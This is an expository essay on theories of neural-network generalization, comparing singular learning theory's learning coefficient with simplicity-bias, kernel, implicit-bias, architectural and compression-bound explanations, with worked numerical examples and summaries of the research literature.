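Murfet conceded the general possibility without working through an example. He said one can certainly imagine a learner for which refining an almost correct parameter is prohibitively hard near the zero function and very easy near x². He thought Skalse's intuition that zero is simpler came from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The learning coefficient instead measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with the parameters of a given model. Skalse answered that he knew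 this, and that the difference was exactly what he meant his example to show. Neither found a technical claim they disagreed on.

Another commenter thought the comparison with Kolmogorov complexity was misplaced. They compared the theory to the prediction that light follows a locally fastest path through a medium, which is informative even though that path need not be the simplest. Singular learning theory likewise makes predictions relative to a loss landscape, and experiments sometimes confirm them. Skalse replied that no conclusion about generalization follows from the landscape without assumptions about the parameter-function map.

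A third commenter asked why the polynomial should count against the theory unless neural networks actually learn the functions with short programs. Skalse replied that he was making a narrower claim. His polynomial learner satisfies the theory's assumptions and would generalize badly from little data, so theorems that appear to prove good generalization must prove something else. That argument holds even though his reasoning about λ is wrong, because the 17-to-1 preference for x⁴ is real.

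In 2024, Filan asked Murfet a similar question about what we can learn from complexity as measured by λ about things we cared about before hearing of the theory. Murfet gave a more practical answer. He said that if we know two qualitatively different solutions to a problem and can estimate λ for each, we can predict which one the posterior gives more weight, and then test whether training also tends to find that one. This use of λ doesn't require the favored solution to be simple in any other sense, but we have to know the candidate solutions in advance.

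### Does the theory ignore the parameter-function map?

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, found the third premise puzzling. The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions, so the theory does take the map into account. Skalse's polynomial was supposed to pose a problem for the theory because its map is contorted. Forré could not tell whether the complaint was that the theory ignores the map or that it accounts for it in a complicated way.

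The table of cubic models supports Forré on the literal point, because the three models differ only in their maps and λ differs with them. But Skalse needs only the weaker premise that the theorems hold for every suitable map and do not specify which kind a neural network has. Forré's reply does not refute this premise, which implies that the theorems alone cannot explain why networks do better than other models. The theory could still explain this if someone worked out λ for actual architectures and added the result, so the premise does not show that the theory is unable to do so "at its core".

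Skalse's point about the prior is stronger. Any prior whose density is positive and finite near the solutions gives the same λ, so a prior without a spike like the one above affects only the bounded term of the free energy. Filan raised this with Murfet because people often think of a network's random starting weights as its prior, and the scale of those weights is known to affect what some networks learn. Murfet agreed that the prior stops mattering for very large n. But in his group's experiments on a toy model of superposition (a small network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions), the bounded term was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes they used. He speculated that this term might also account for the effects of the starting weights. If so, part of the inductive bias at realistic sample sizes lies in a term that the theory leaves largely unspecified.

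Forré still considers λ/n a very satisfying answer for Bayesian learning. He compares it to the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many points a class of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. The VC dimension depends only on the class of functions and bounds the worst case, while λ also depends on the truth and the prior and describes the average case. He suggested that Skalse's post shows that deep learning researchers want to know something the theory doesn't currently provide. A self-described proponent objected to the post's title, arguing that Watanabe never claimed to explain deep learning in practice, so the criticism should name the theory's proponents. Skalse agreed that the theorems are true and non-trivial, and said he disputed only their significance for deep learning.

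### Degeneracy that depends on the function

Hoogland defended the link between λ and simplicity by distinguishing two kinds of symmetry. He argued that the polynomial's symmetries are generic, because one can double θ₂ and halve θ₃ without changing the function, whatever the weights are. Neural networks also have symmetries that exist only at some weights, and he considers these the ones that matter.

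His example is a ReLU network with one input, which computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears. The position where the pieces join can then move along the combined piece without changing the function, until it reaches the next kink. A function with fewer kinks therefore leaves more parameters free.

Such a network can be written as a sum of four terms aᵢ·ReLU(x − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the position of a kink and aᵢ is the change of slope there, so it has eight parameters. If the true function has four kinks within the range of the inputs, no parameter is free and λ is 4. If it has three, the spare unit can have a = 0 and any value of b, so λ is at most 3.5. For the zero function, λ is at most 2. In the polynomial model λ was 5/2 for every function, so Hoogland's diagnosis was essentially right, although the crossings in that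 model do affect m.

Skalse accepted that simpler functions probably do have more local degeneracies in neural networks. But he insisted that this depends entirely on how one parameterizes the functions, and the cubic models show that he is right. Hoogland pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity also depends on an arbitrary choice, the computer that runs the programs. But switching computers changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for every function. Hoogland hoped for something similar for λ, and offered what he called a wild conjecture that a monotonic function connects the learning coefficients of any two model classes. Skalse suspected that the conjecture as written was trivially true. If it means that all model classes rank functions in the same order, then (1 − u³)x² and v³x² are a counterexample, since they rank x² and zero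 in opposite orders. A version restricted to realistic architectures could still be true.

Carroll also thought the polynomial "quite pathological" and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice. He cited an experiment from his own series of posts, in which the posterior gave more weight to a one-node subnetwork than to a two-node network. Skalse agreed on both counts. He wrote that low λ is "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks. His point was only that the mathematics does not establish this, so any claim about networks' inductive bias needs additional assumptions. This is a large concession, because it disputes the supporters' argument but not their conclusion. He also thinks that, with those assumptions, the bias toward simple functions follows directly from the parameter-function map, without λ.

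### Wide networks and narrow truths

One commenter tried to derive the missing assumption from the theory itself. If a network of width three generates the data and a network of width four learns from them, the learner can leave one unit unused or split one unit's contribution between two units with the same incoming weights. Either option creates directions in weight space along which the function stays constant. If a network of width four generates the data instead, the learner lacks these extra degeneracies. A wide network therefore has a lower λ when a narrower one would suffice than when all its units are needed, as in the earlier example where the network uses only 100 of its 512 units.

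Skalse asked whether this simply assumes that the inductive bias of neural networks matches our expectations about the world. The commenter replied that it instead assumes that small networks are a good match for the processes that generate real data. Skalse answered that the two assumptions are equivalent if we also assume that neural networks favour functions that small networks can describe, and he thought this extra assumption was fairly easy to justify.

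The easy addition is a good part of what supporters need. Answering question (ii) requires a fact specific to neural networks, and "λ is lower for functions that a narrower network can compute" is one, with no counterpart for the polynomial. The remaining assumption, that real data resemble the output of small networks, is about the world, and no theorem about learners could prove it. Skalse's explanation also needs an assumption about the world, that real problems mostly have short programs behind them, and he says this cannot be established mathematically. It therefore seems unfair to fault only the supporters for relying on such an assumption.

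In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024) explicitly assume that a short program generates the data. They define a simple programming language and a description length for ReLU networks. Under this assumption, they prove that the network with the shortest description among those that fit the training set exactly will, with high probability, generalize. One of their examples is testing whether a number is prime. Their learner is defined to choose the shortest description, so the theorem does not show that ordinary training favors short descriptions.

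*From SLT to AIT*, a later post from the AI company Goodfire, tries to connect volume in parameter space with program length. It conjectures that a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the network's parameters would predict about as well as one with a uniform prior over programs for a computer with limited time and memory, up to a fixed penalty for describing the computer within the network. If this were true, neural networks would inherit the preference for short programs, and the gap that Skalse identified would close.

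The author expects the conjecture to fail for arbitrary architectures, because polynomials are also a parameterized family of functions, and a uniform prior over polynomials probably behaves nothing like one over programs. The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate such a computer, including recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps. The author first thought this ability was enough, but could not find a proof for transformers, and now suspects that the architecture may need some further property that nobody has yet identified.

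## The view that volume in weight space does the work

Skalse's preferred explanation comes from research he did at Oxford with Ard Louis, Chris Mingard and Guillermo Valle-Pérez. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he reduces it to two claims. The first is that if we draw a network's weights at random, simple functions come up exponentially more often than complex ones. The second is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, behaves roughly like drawing random sets of weights until one fits the training data. If both are true, a trained network will probably compute a simple function, and it will generalize if simple functions tend to be accurate on real-world data.

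The central quantity is P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. This is the share of weight space that gives f, weighted by the distribution the weights are drawn from.

### Counting functions in random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured P(f) in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, of which there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

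A few functions appeared again and again, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat a function if all were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one took up about 1.1% of weight space. Extrapolating this curve to all 2¹²⁸ functions gives an estimated range for P(f) of 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can directly show only about the top ten of those orders of magnitude. The common functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how well a simple compression program can shorten the list of outputs. Results were similar with other complexity measures and other distributions of the weights.

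They also drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network (a type designed for images) and looked at how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. More complex labellings were again less probable.

### Where the bound comes from

Valle Pérez and his co-authors connect these counts to a general bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the parameter-function map but not on f. The bound descends from Levin's coding theorem, a result in the mathematics of program length. A commenter under Skalse's post sketched the reasoning. Suppose that the map and the distribution of weights have a short description. A program can then work out P(f) for every function and give the probable ones short codewords, so that f gets a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. The description of the map followed by the codeword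 is a program for f, and it cannot be shorter than the shortest one. Hence

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + length of the map's description + a constant,

and rearranging gives the bound with a = 1. The factor a enters because compression programs only approximate K.

The bound prevents complex functions from being common but allows simple ones to be rare. Valle Pérez and his co-authors acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that a map is biased at all. For example, a lookup table with 128 random bits, one for each input, gives every function probability 2⁻¹²⁸. This satisfies the bound because no function needs many more than 128 bits to describe, but the table predicts nothing about inputs it hasn't seen. The bound also applies to polynomials, because their parameter-function map is simple. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, a 2025 paper on biology, lists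 many other systems with the same pattern, including RNA and protein shapes and models of financial time series.

The commenter concluded that the bound doesn't explain why networks do better than other models. Every simple map gives complex functions little weight. We still need to explain why networks give little weight to so few of the useful simple functions. Some do get little weight, since a network without loops cannot easily express a short program that contains a loop. The case for networks in particular therefore depends on the sampling experiments, not on Levin's theorem.

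### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, including Skalse, tested the claim about training in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For their main task, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They trained it a million times from different random starts, stopped each run as soon as the network made no training errors, and recorded how it labelled the test images. They counted each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labellings as a separate function. They then drew a million samples from an estimate of the Bayesian posterior.

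The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Agreement was similar with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

This is strong evidence that the bias is largely present before training, with two reservations. First, the Bayesian samples came from a Gaussian process, a model that networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide, and not from sampling the finite network's own weights. Second, the 10³⁰ figure may make the test look harder than it is. Both methods get fewer than two of the 100 images wrong on average, and Mingard and his co-authors found that errors on different images are nearly independent. The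 two methods therefore mostly have to agree on which few images are hard in order to agree on the probabilities of whole functions.

The guess-and-check method avoids the Gaussian process by drawing random weights repeatedly until a draw classifies every training example correctly. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, report that Chiang and colleagues (2023) used it in small experiments and found that the resulting networks generalized as well as networks trained with SGD. The method doesn't use gradient descent, so gradient descent cannot explain why these networks generalized. Guess-and-check is limited to small problems because a learner with no bias would need about 2ⁿ guesses to fit n binary labels, and even a strongly biased one needs too many as n grows.

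### Weakening the bias

In the 2018 experiments, the bias toward simplicity hardly changed with the distribution of the weights, so some other property of the networks could have been responsible for good generalization. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by using networks of tanh units, whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1. The bias in these networks weakens as the spread σ_w of the random weights increases. The team compared σ_w = 1 with σ_w = 8, using the same 128 inputs as before and ten layers of 40 units.

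The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Random networks came close to this at σ_w = 1. The cancellation depends on the exact rate of decay. If P(f) fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 would together be about a million times more probable than those of complexity zero. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, yet random networks nearly always computed complex ones.

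Mingard and his co-authors trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the networks with σ_w = 8 did much worse. On very complex targets, both did badly, and a learner that chose uniformly among all functions that fit did no better than chance. Multiplying the measured prior by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data broadly predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. Increasing σ_w also made larger networks generalize worse when they were trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

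This is the best evidence for the volume account, because it changes the bias and shows that generalization changes with it. The spread σ_w also determines where SGD starts, so comparing trained networks doesn't fully isolate the effect of the bias. But the successful Bayesian prediction makes it less likely that the starting point alone explains the result.

They limit their claim to what they call the first-order question, why models with so much capacity generalize at all. They treat differences in architecture as part of a second-order question, how to improve a network that already generalizes. So they don't try to explain the gap between 86% and 52% on CIFAR-10, since both networks do far better than guessing. In the 2020 experiments, though, adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, to a convolutional network cut its error on clothing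 pictures from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also raised the probability of the best function found, both in training and in the Bayesian estimate. The parameter-function map can therefore reflect the effect of an architecture, but we can't tell from a general preference for simplicity which architecture will suit photographs.

They also allow that SGD may add useful biases of its own, especially by learning features of the data. In the 2023 preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues wrote that the full question of why deep networks generalize so well remains open.

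### A theorem for finite data

Buzaglo and his co-authors prove that guess-and-check works if a narrow network, the teacher, could have produced the labels. The student is a wider network of the same depth, and each of its weights takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. If the number of training examples n exceeds

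[log(1/p) + 3·log(2/δ)] / ε,

then a random student that fits them all will, with probability at least 1 − δ, misclassify less than a fraction ε of new examples.

The proof starts from the fact that guess-and-check would find the teacher's function after about 1/p guesses, so it usually stops by then. In effect, it chooses among about 1/p candidates that were fixed before the data was seen. A candidate with error rate ε classifies all n examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εn). For all the bad candidates to fail, n has to exceed log(1/p)/ε by some margin.

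It remains to show that p is not too small. With one hidden layer, a student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's and the others have outgoing weights of zero, which leaves their incoming weights free. For d₀ inputs, a teacher with d* hidden units and a student with d, this gives

log(1/p) ≤ [d*·(d₀ + 1) + d + 1]·log Q.

Each additional hidden unit gives the student d₀ + 2 more parameters but adds only one log Q to the bound.

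Suppose a teacher has three hidden units and a student has 1,000, both receive MNIST-sized images of 784 pixels, and each weight can take 256 values. The student has 786,001 parameters, but the number in square brackets is only 3,356. About 186,000 examples are then enough to guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence, whereas a bound that counts every parameter would require about 44 million. The guarantee holds even though the student has about four times as many parameters as examples, which answers question (i), how an overparameterized model can generalize at all, without assuming unlimited data.

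The theorem also makes rigorous the previous section's argument that a wide network has spare freedom when a narrower one would suffice. But it is of little use for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 examples. If a teacher needed 100 of 512 hidden units, as in the earlier example, the same guarantee for a two-class version of the task would require about 13 million examples.

The bound also gets slightly worse as the student gets wider, so it can explain why extra width does little harm, but not why it often helps. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) compared random networks with SGD-trained ones, all with zero training error, when data were scarce. Greater width improved generalization, which they attribute to SGD rather than to the architecture. Greater depth made generalization worse, but random and trained networks behaved similarly, so they attribute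 that effect to the architecture. Volume accounts for their result on depth but not for the one on width.

### The constant and the exponent

Both accounts are about the volume of good weights, which follows the volume law V(t) ≈ c·t^λ if we leave out the logarithm. Singular learning theory emphasizes the exponent λ, while Louis's group in effect measures the constant c.

For the network with 128 possible inputs, the exponent λ is 0 if we measure error by wrong labels. If all inputs are equally likely, a network that gets any of them wrong has an error rate of at least 1/128. For any tolerance t below that, the good weights are exactly those that compute the true function, so V(t) stays at P(f) and c = P(f). When a network has to match real numbers or probabilities, the weights that match exactly usually have no volume, so V(t) goes to zero with t, and λ determines how fast.

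After n examples, a solution that reproduces the truth has posterior weight proportional to C·n^(−λ), where C is c times a factor that depends only on λ. Suppose solution A has λ = 10 and solution B has λ = 12, but C is e²⁰ times larger for B. The odds of B over A are then e²⁰/n², so the two solutions have equal weight when n = e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| Training examples | Posterior odds, B to A |
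|---|---|
| 100 | 49,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 485 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 22,026 | 1 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 to 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 2,061 |

With fewer than 22,000 examples, someone who looked only at λ would predict the wrong solution. With more, someone who looked only at the constant would. (If c rather than C differed by e²⁰, the crossover would come at about 253,000 examples, because the extra factor is 132 times larger for λ = 12 than for λ = 10.)

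A ratio of e²⁰ is less than nine orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the 39 that Valle Pérez and his co-authors estimated for a tiny network. But a difference of 2 in λ is also small for a network with a million weights. If the difference were 100, the constant would have to be e¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger to compensate at n = 22,000. Which term matters more depends on the network and the task, and we can't tell from the sample size alone.

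Both accounts predict that training ends where good weights are plentiful, and both treat SGD as approximately Bayesian. Free energy is also central to both. Valle Pérez and his co-authors bound the error rate, up to small corrections, by −log P(S)/n, where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. This −log P(S) is the free energy of a learner that gives each dataset a likelihood of one if the weights fit it and zero otherwise.

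They differ on the effect of the spread of the initial weights. Changing this spread does not change λ, so the leading term of the free energy predicts no difference between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. The 2025 experiment found a large difference with 64 training examples. Singular learning theory can account for this difference only through the bounded term of the free energy.

They also differ on how more data affects solutions that fit equally well. The two bracket-checking algorithms in Wang and Murfet's experiment both classify all the training data correctly, however much there is. If we count functions by their labels, more data rules out neither algorithm, so the odds between them stay fixed. If the output probabilities matter and one algorithm's λ is lower by 2, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples multiplies the odds in its favour by 100. Training many networks on increasing amounts of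 such data could test this, if the effect of sample size could be separated from that of other changes in training.

### Does the algebraic geometry add anything?

Some critics think that the volume account already contains everything useful in singular learning theory. They point out that the idea of redundant weights favouring simple functions goes back to the 1990s and needed no algebraic geometry. Computers store weights with finite precision, so weight space is a fine grid, and we can count points instead of measuring volumes. For the model y = abx, with a million grid points spread over the square, about 56,000 have K below 0.0001. We can find this number without knowing that λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Those values describe what happens as the grid becomes infinitely fine and the data unlimited, and the critics doubt that we can learn anything new about real networks from this limit.

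The critics add that every point on the two axes computes the same function, zero, so the posterior's concentration near the crossing does not affect the predictions. They also argue that if very fine structure mattered for generalization, networks should have become worse when engineers switched to less precise numbers, and they say this did not happen.

Where the posterior concentrates can matter if training stops before reaching an exact solution. If a and b are each 0.1 away from their values at the crossing, K is 0.0001. If they are each 0.1 away from a = 0, b = 1, K is about 0.01, a hundred times larger.

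The better reply is that, in practice, counting works only in very small networks, because a function with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will almost certainly not turn up in ten billion draws. Researchers can instead estimate λ around a single solution of a large trained network, without drawing random networks. The commenter who criticized Skalse's use of the upper bound saw this as the theory's contribution, a way to estimate how much of weight space a function occupies. But λ gives only the exponent of that volume, not the constant.

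## Explanations from kernels, optimization and architecture

Much of the research on generalization starts from the behaviour of very wide networks, the path of gradient descent, the network's architecture, or how far the trained network can be compressed. It uses neither λ nor the volume of weight space. Some of this work gives numerical results at sample sizes where λ/n is not credible, so it is a useful standard for judging singular learning theory.

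### Wide networks as kernel regression

When a network is very wide, training changes each weight only slightly. The output is then nearly a linear function of those changes, and training amounts to kernel regression, an older method that predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. In 2018, Arthur Jacot and his co-authors worked out the kernel for infinitely wide networks, which is called the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same small changes to the weights affect the outputs for both. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel depends on the architecture but not on the training data.

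Every kernel has a set of modes, which are patterns over the inputs, and each mode has an eigenvalue. Regression needs fewer examples to learn modes with larger eigenvalues. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average squared error on new data. If the labels contain no noise, the regression fits them exactly and there are more modes than examples, the formula reduces to

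error = Σ pᵢ·(1 − qᵢ)² / (1 − Σ qᵢ²/n), with qᵢ = nηᵢ/(nηᵢ + κ).

Here ηᵢ is the eigenvalue of mode i, pᵢ is the share of the target function in that mode, and qᵢ is the fraction of the mode that regression recovers on average. The constant κ is chosen so that the qᵢ add up to n, the number of examples. Regression on n examples therefore recovers the equivalent of n full modes, mostly from the modes with large eigenvalues.

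Suppose a kernel has ten modes with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001, and we train on 100 examples. Solving for κ gives q = 0.99 for the ten large modes and 0.09 for the others. If the target lies entirely in the ten large modes, the error is about 0.01% of the error from always predicting zero. If it lies entirely in the thousand small modes, the figure is 101%, so the regression does no better than predicting zero. The model has 1,010 coefficients in both cases, so the number of coefficients can't explain the difference.

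Canatar and colleagues call this match between the target and the large modes task-model alignment. They tested the formula on two MNIST tasks, distinguishing 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s, using the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but more of the 0/1 target lay in the top modes. The predicted error fell faster for the 0/1 task, and the experiments closely matched the predictions. Their derivation lets the number of examples go to infinity, but they found that the formula described average errors well even with a few examples. One likely reason is that, in the case they solve explicitly, the number of modes grows in proportion to the number of examples, whereas λ/n assumes a fixed model and ever more data.

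The worked example counts against the view that large models need degeneracy to generalize. Regression on 1,010 modes is a regular model, so λ = 505 for every target. At n = 100, λ/n is 5.05 whether the actual error is 0.01% or 101%. Kernel theory and singular learning theory do agree when data are plentiful. With noisy labels and more than 1,010 examples, the kernel formula, converted to Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives 505/(n − 1,010), which approaches λ/n as n grows but is still about twice λ/n at n = 2,000.

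The main criticism of kernel theory is that it leaves out feature learning. Boaz Barak of Harvard told Communications of the ACM that neural networks learn their features from the data, so an explanation of their success has to go beyond kernels. Andrea Montanari of Stanford added that it is easy to find examples where networks work well and no kernel method does. Mikhail Belkin, who has championed kernels as a model of deep learning, was hopeful but not certain that they would be enough. Using the formula also requires knowing how the target divides among the modes. Canatar and his co-authors computed this from labelled data, so they could explain a learning curve but not forecast it from the architecture alone.

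### What gradient descent prefers

When parameters outnumber examples, a linear model usually has infinitely many exact solutions, and the training method determines which one we get. Suppose we train the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example with input (2, 1) and output 5. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of (2, 1), so weights that start at zero stay on the line through zero and (2, 1), and they end at (2, 1). This is the exact solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), 2.24, compared with 5 for the solution (0, 5). Johannsen (2026) notes in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent in linear models generally tends towards minimum-norm solutions. Researchers call this an implicit bias, because the loss contains no penalty on large weights. All the exact solutions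 have the same training loss, and the local λ computed from that loss is 1/2 for each of them, so λ cannot predict which one gradient descent will reach.

The corresponding theorem for classification concerns linear classifiers on separable data, which a flat boundary can divide without error. Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss never reaches a minimum on such data, because once the boundary separates the classes, doubling all the weights always lowers the loss. As the weights grow, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and further steps mostly push the boundary away from them. The direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary whose distance from the nearest example is as large as possible. Classical bounds for such classifiers can depend on that distance instead of the number of weights, so they can explain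 good generalization in models of any size.

Convergence can be very slow, though. Suppose the input (1, 0) has label +1 and (0, −3) has label −1. The maximum-margin boundary has w₁/w₂ = 3. Gradient descent starting from zero with small steps gives the following.

| Training time (steps × step size) | w₁ | w₂ | w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 3.03 | 2.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 5.34 | 2.59 |
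| 1,000,000,000,000 | 27.6 | 9.94 | 2.78 |

This theorem therefore has a similar weakness to λ/n, except that its limit is endless training instead of endless data.

For deep networks, many researchers have looked for a bias in the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Johannsen found that smaller batches consistently gave lower test error and flatter solutions. Between small and large batches, the curvature of the loss in its sharpest direction differed by a factor of 11.8 and generalization by 1.61 percentage points. This is a correlation from a single-author preprint, and rescaling ReLU weights can change the curvature without changing the function the network computes. In a unit that computes a·ReLU(bx), changing a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1 leaves the output the same but multiplies the curvature by 50.

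Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that networks can generalize without the biases of stochastic optimization. He cites Geiping and colleagues (2021), who trained large networks almost as well with full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, as with SGD. Full-batch gradient descent could still have favored particular solutions, however. Guess-and-check avoids gradient descent too, but it is feasible only on small problems. Peleg and Hein, by contrast, attribute the benefit of extra width in their experiments to SGD. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told *Communications of the ACM* that efforts to characterize the implicit bias of neural networks formally had failed. He compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack and said "it also might be that the needle is not there."

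### What convolution builds in

A fully connected network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network connects each unit to a small patch of the image and uses the same weights for every patch. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that this design can greatly reduce the number of training examples a network needs.

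The proof relies on a symmetry of ordinary training. If we rotate or reflect all the inputs, for both training and testing, a fully connected network that starts from random Gaussian weights and learns by SGD is as likely to make each prediction as before. In the simplest example, each input has d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that number. Suppose a position was always zero in training. Flipping the sign of that position is a reflection that leaves every training example unchanged but turns a test input with +1 there into one with −1. The network is therefore equally likely to answer "plus" for both inputs, although their labels are opposite, so on average it gets half of such cases right. After d/2 examples, at least half of the positions are still unseen, so the expected error is at least 25%. A convolutional network that applies one shared weight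 at every position can learn the whole rule from a single example.

The main theorem concerns a harder task, deciding whether the first half of the input has a larger sum of squares than the second. Fully connected networks need a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while a number that doesn't depend on d is enough for a convolutional network. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so d² is about 9.4 million, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. Li and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled by whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second. Convolutional networks with ten channels per layer consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer.

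The symmetry argument also applies to a Bayesian fully connected network with a Gaussian prior that is equally wide in every direction, so singular learning theory must also explain the gap. In a regression version of the simplest example, a linear model with d separate weights has λ = d/2, while a model with one shared weight has λ = 1/2. Both models are regular, so λ is half the number of parameters and distinguishes the architectures no better than counting parameters does.

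The two CIFAR-10 networks from Isola's lecture, with test accuracies of 86% and 52%, differ in much more than convolution. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) describes a more controlled comparison that includes locally connected networks, which process small patches as convolutional networks do but have separate weights for each patch. The experiments covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with deep and shallow designs. Each design's width was set so that its fully connected version had about 256 million parameters. In every case, the accuracy gap between locally connected and fully connected networks was much larger than the gap between convolutional and locally connected ones. Most of the benefit of convolution therefore seems to come from processing small patches, and less from sharing weights.

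This most directly answers question (ii), why networks do well on the data people actually train them on, but only for images. It doesn't explain why the fully connected network still labels 52% of the photographs correctly. Li and his co-authors also point out that a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one, so the architecture explains the difference only in combination with the training method. The constraint also need not be built in. Wilson cites a finding by Gruver and colleagues (2023) that trained vision transformers, which lack it, can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do.

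### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

Compression bounds apply to any network that fits in a small enough file, whatever its architecture or training method. The derivation is short. For a network h chosen before seeing the data, the chance that its error rate on n training examples is at least ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2nε²). Give each possible network a prior probability P(h), and choose ε for each one so that this chance equals δ·P(h). Over all networks, the chances add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

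true error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n].

The bound applies to the network that training produces. To make it useful, researchers choose a prior P that favours networks that compress to short files. If a network h compresses to C bits, log 1/P(h) is at most C·log 2 + 2·log C. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network, and replace log 1/P(h) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the prior.

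With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a true error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. For the 512-unit network, with its 1,209,866 parameters stored at 32 bits each, the limit is more than 1,600 points. This bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Non-vacuous bounds for image networks have improved considerably. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first ones for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, but described them as "far from tight". For a tight bound, it set a target of storing a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy in 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size then achieved. By the inequality above, a file that small would bound the gap between training and test accuracy at about 27 percentage points, compared with the actual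 gap of 20. A later method bounded the error of one ImageNet network at 40.9%, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for language models by treating each token (a word or part of a word) as an example. For LLaMA2-7B, compressed to two bits per weight, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version is weaker, at 6.39 bits, because its compressed file is larger, even though the model fits the text better. The bounds apply only to new draws of the next token in contexts that occurred in the training text.

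*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the gap between training and expected loss that shrink as models grow. In its illustrative calculation, a model with a training loss of about 2 nats per token has a gap of at most about 1.8, so its expected loss is at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. But these models have about twenty training tokens per parameter, so they are not overparameterized by token count. Their parameters do outnumber training documents by hundreds to one, and only extreme compression has given non-vacuous bounds at the document level.

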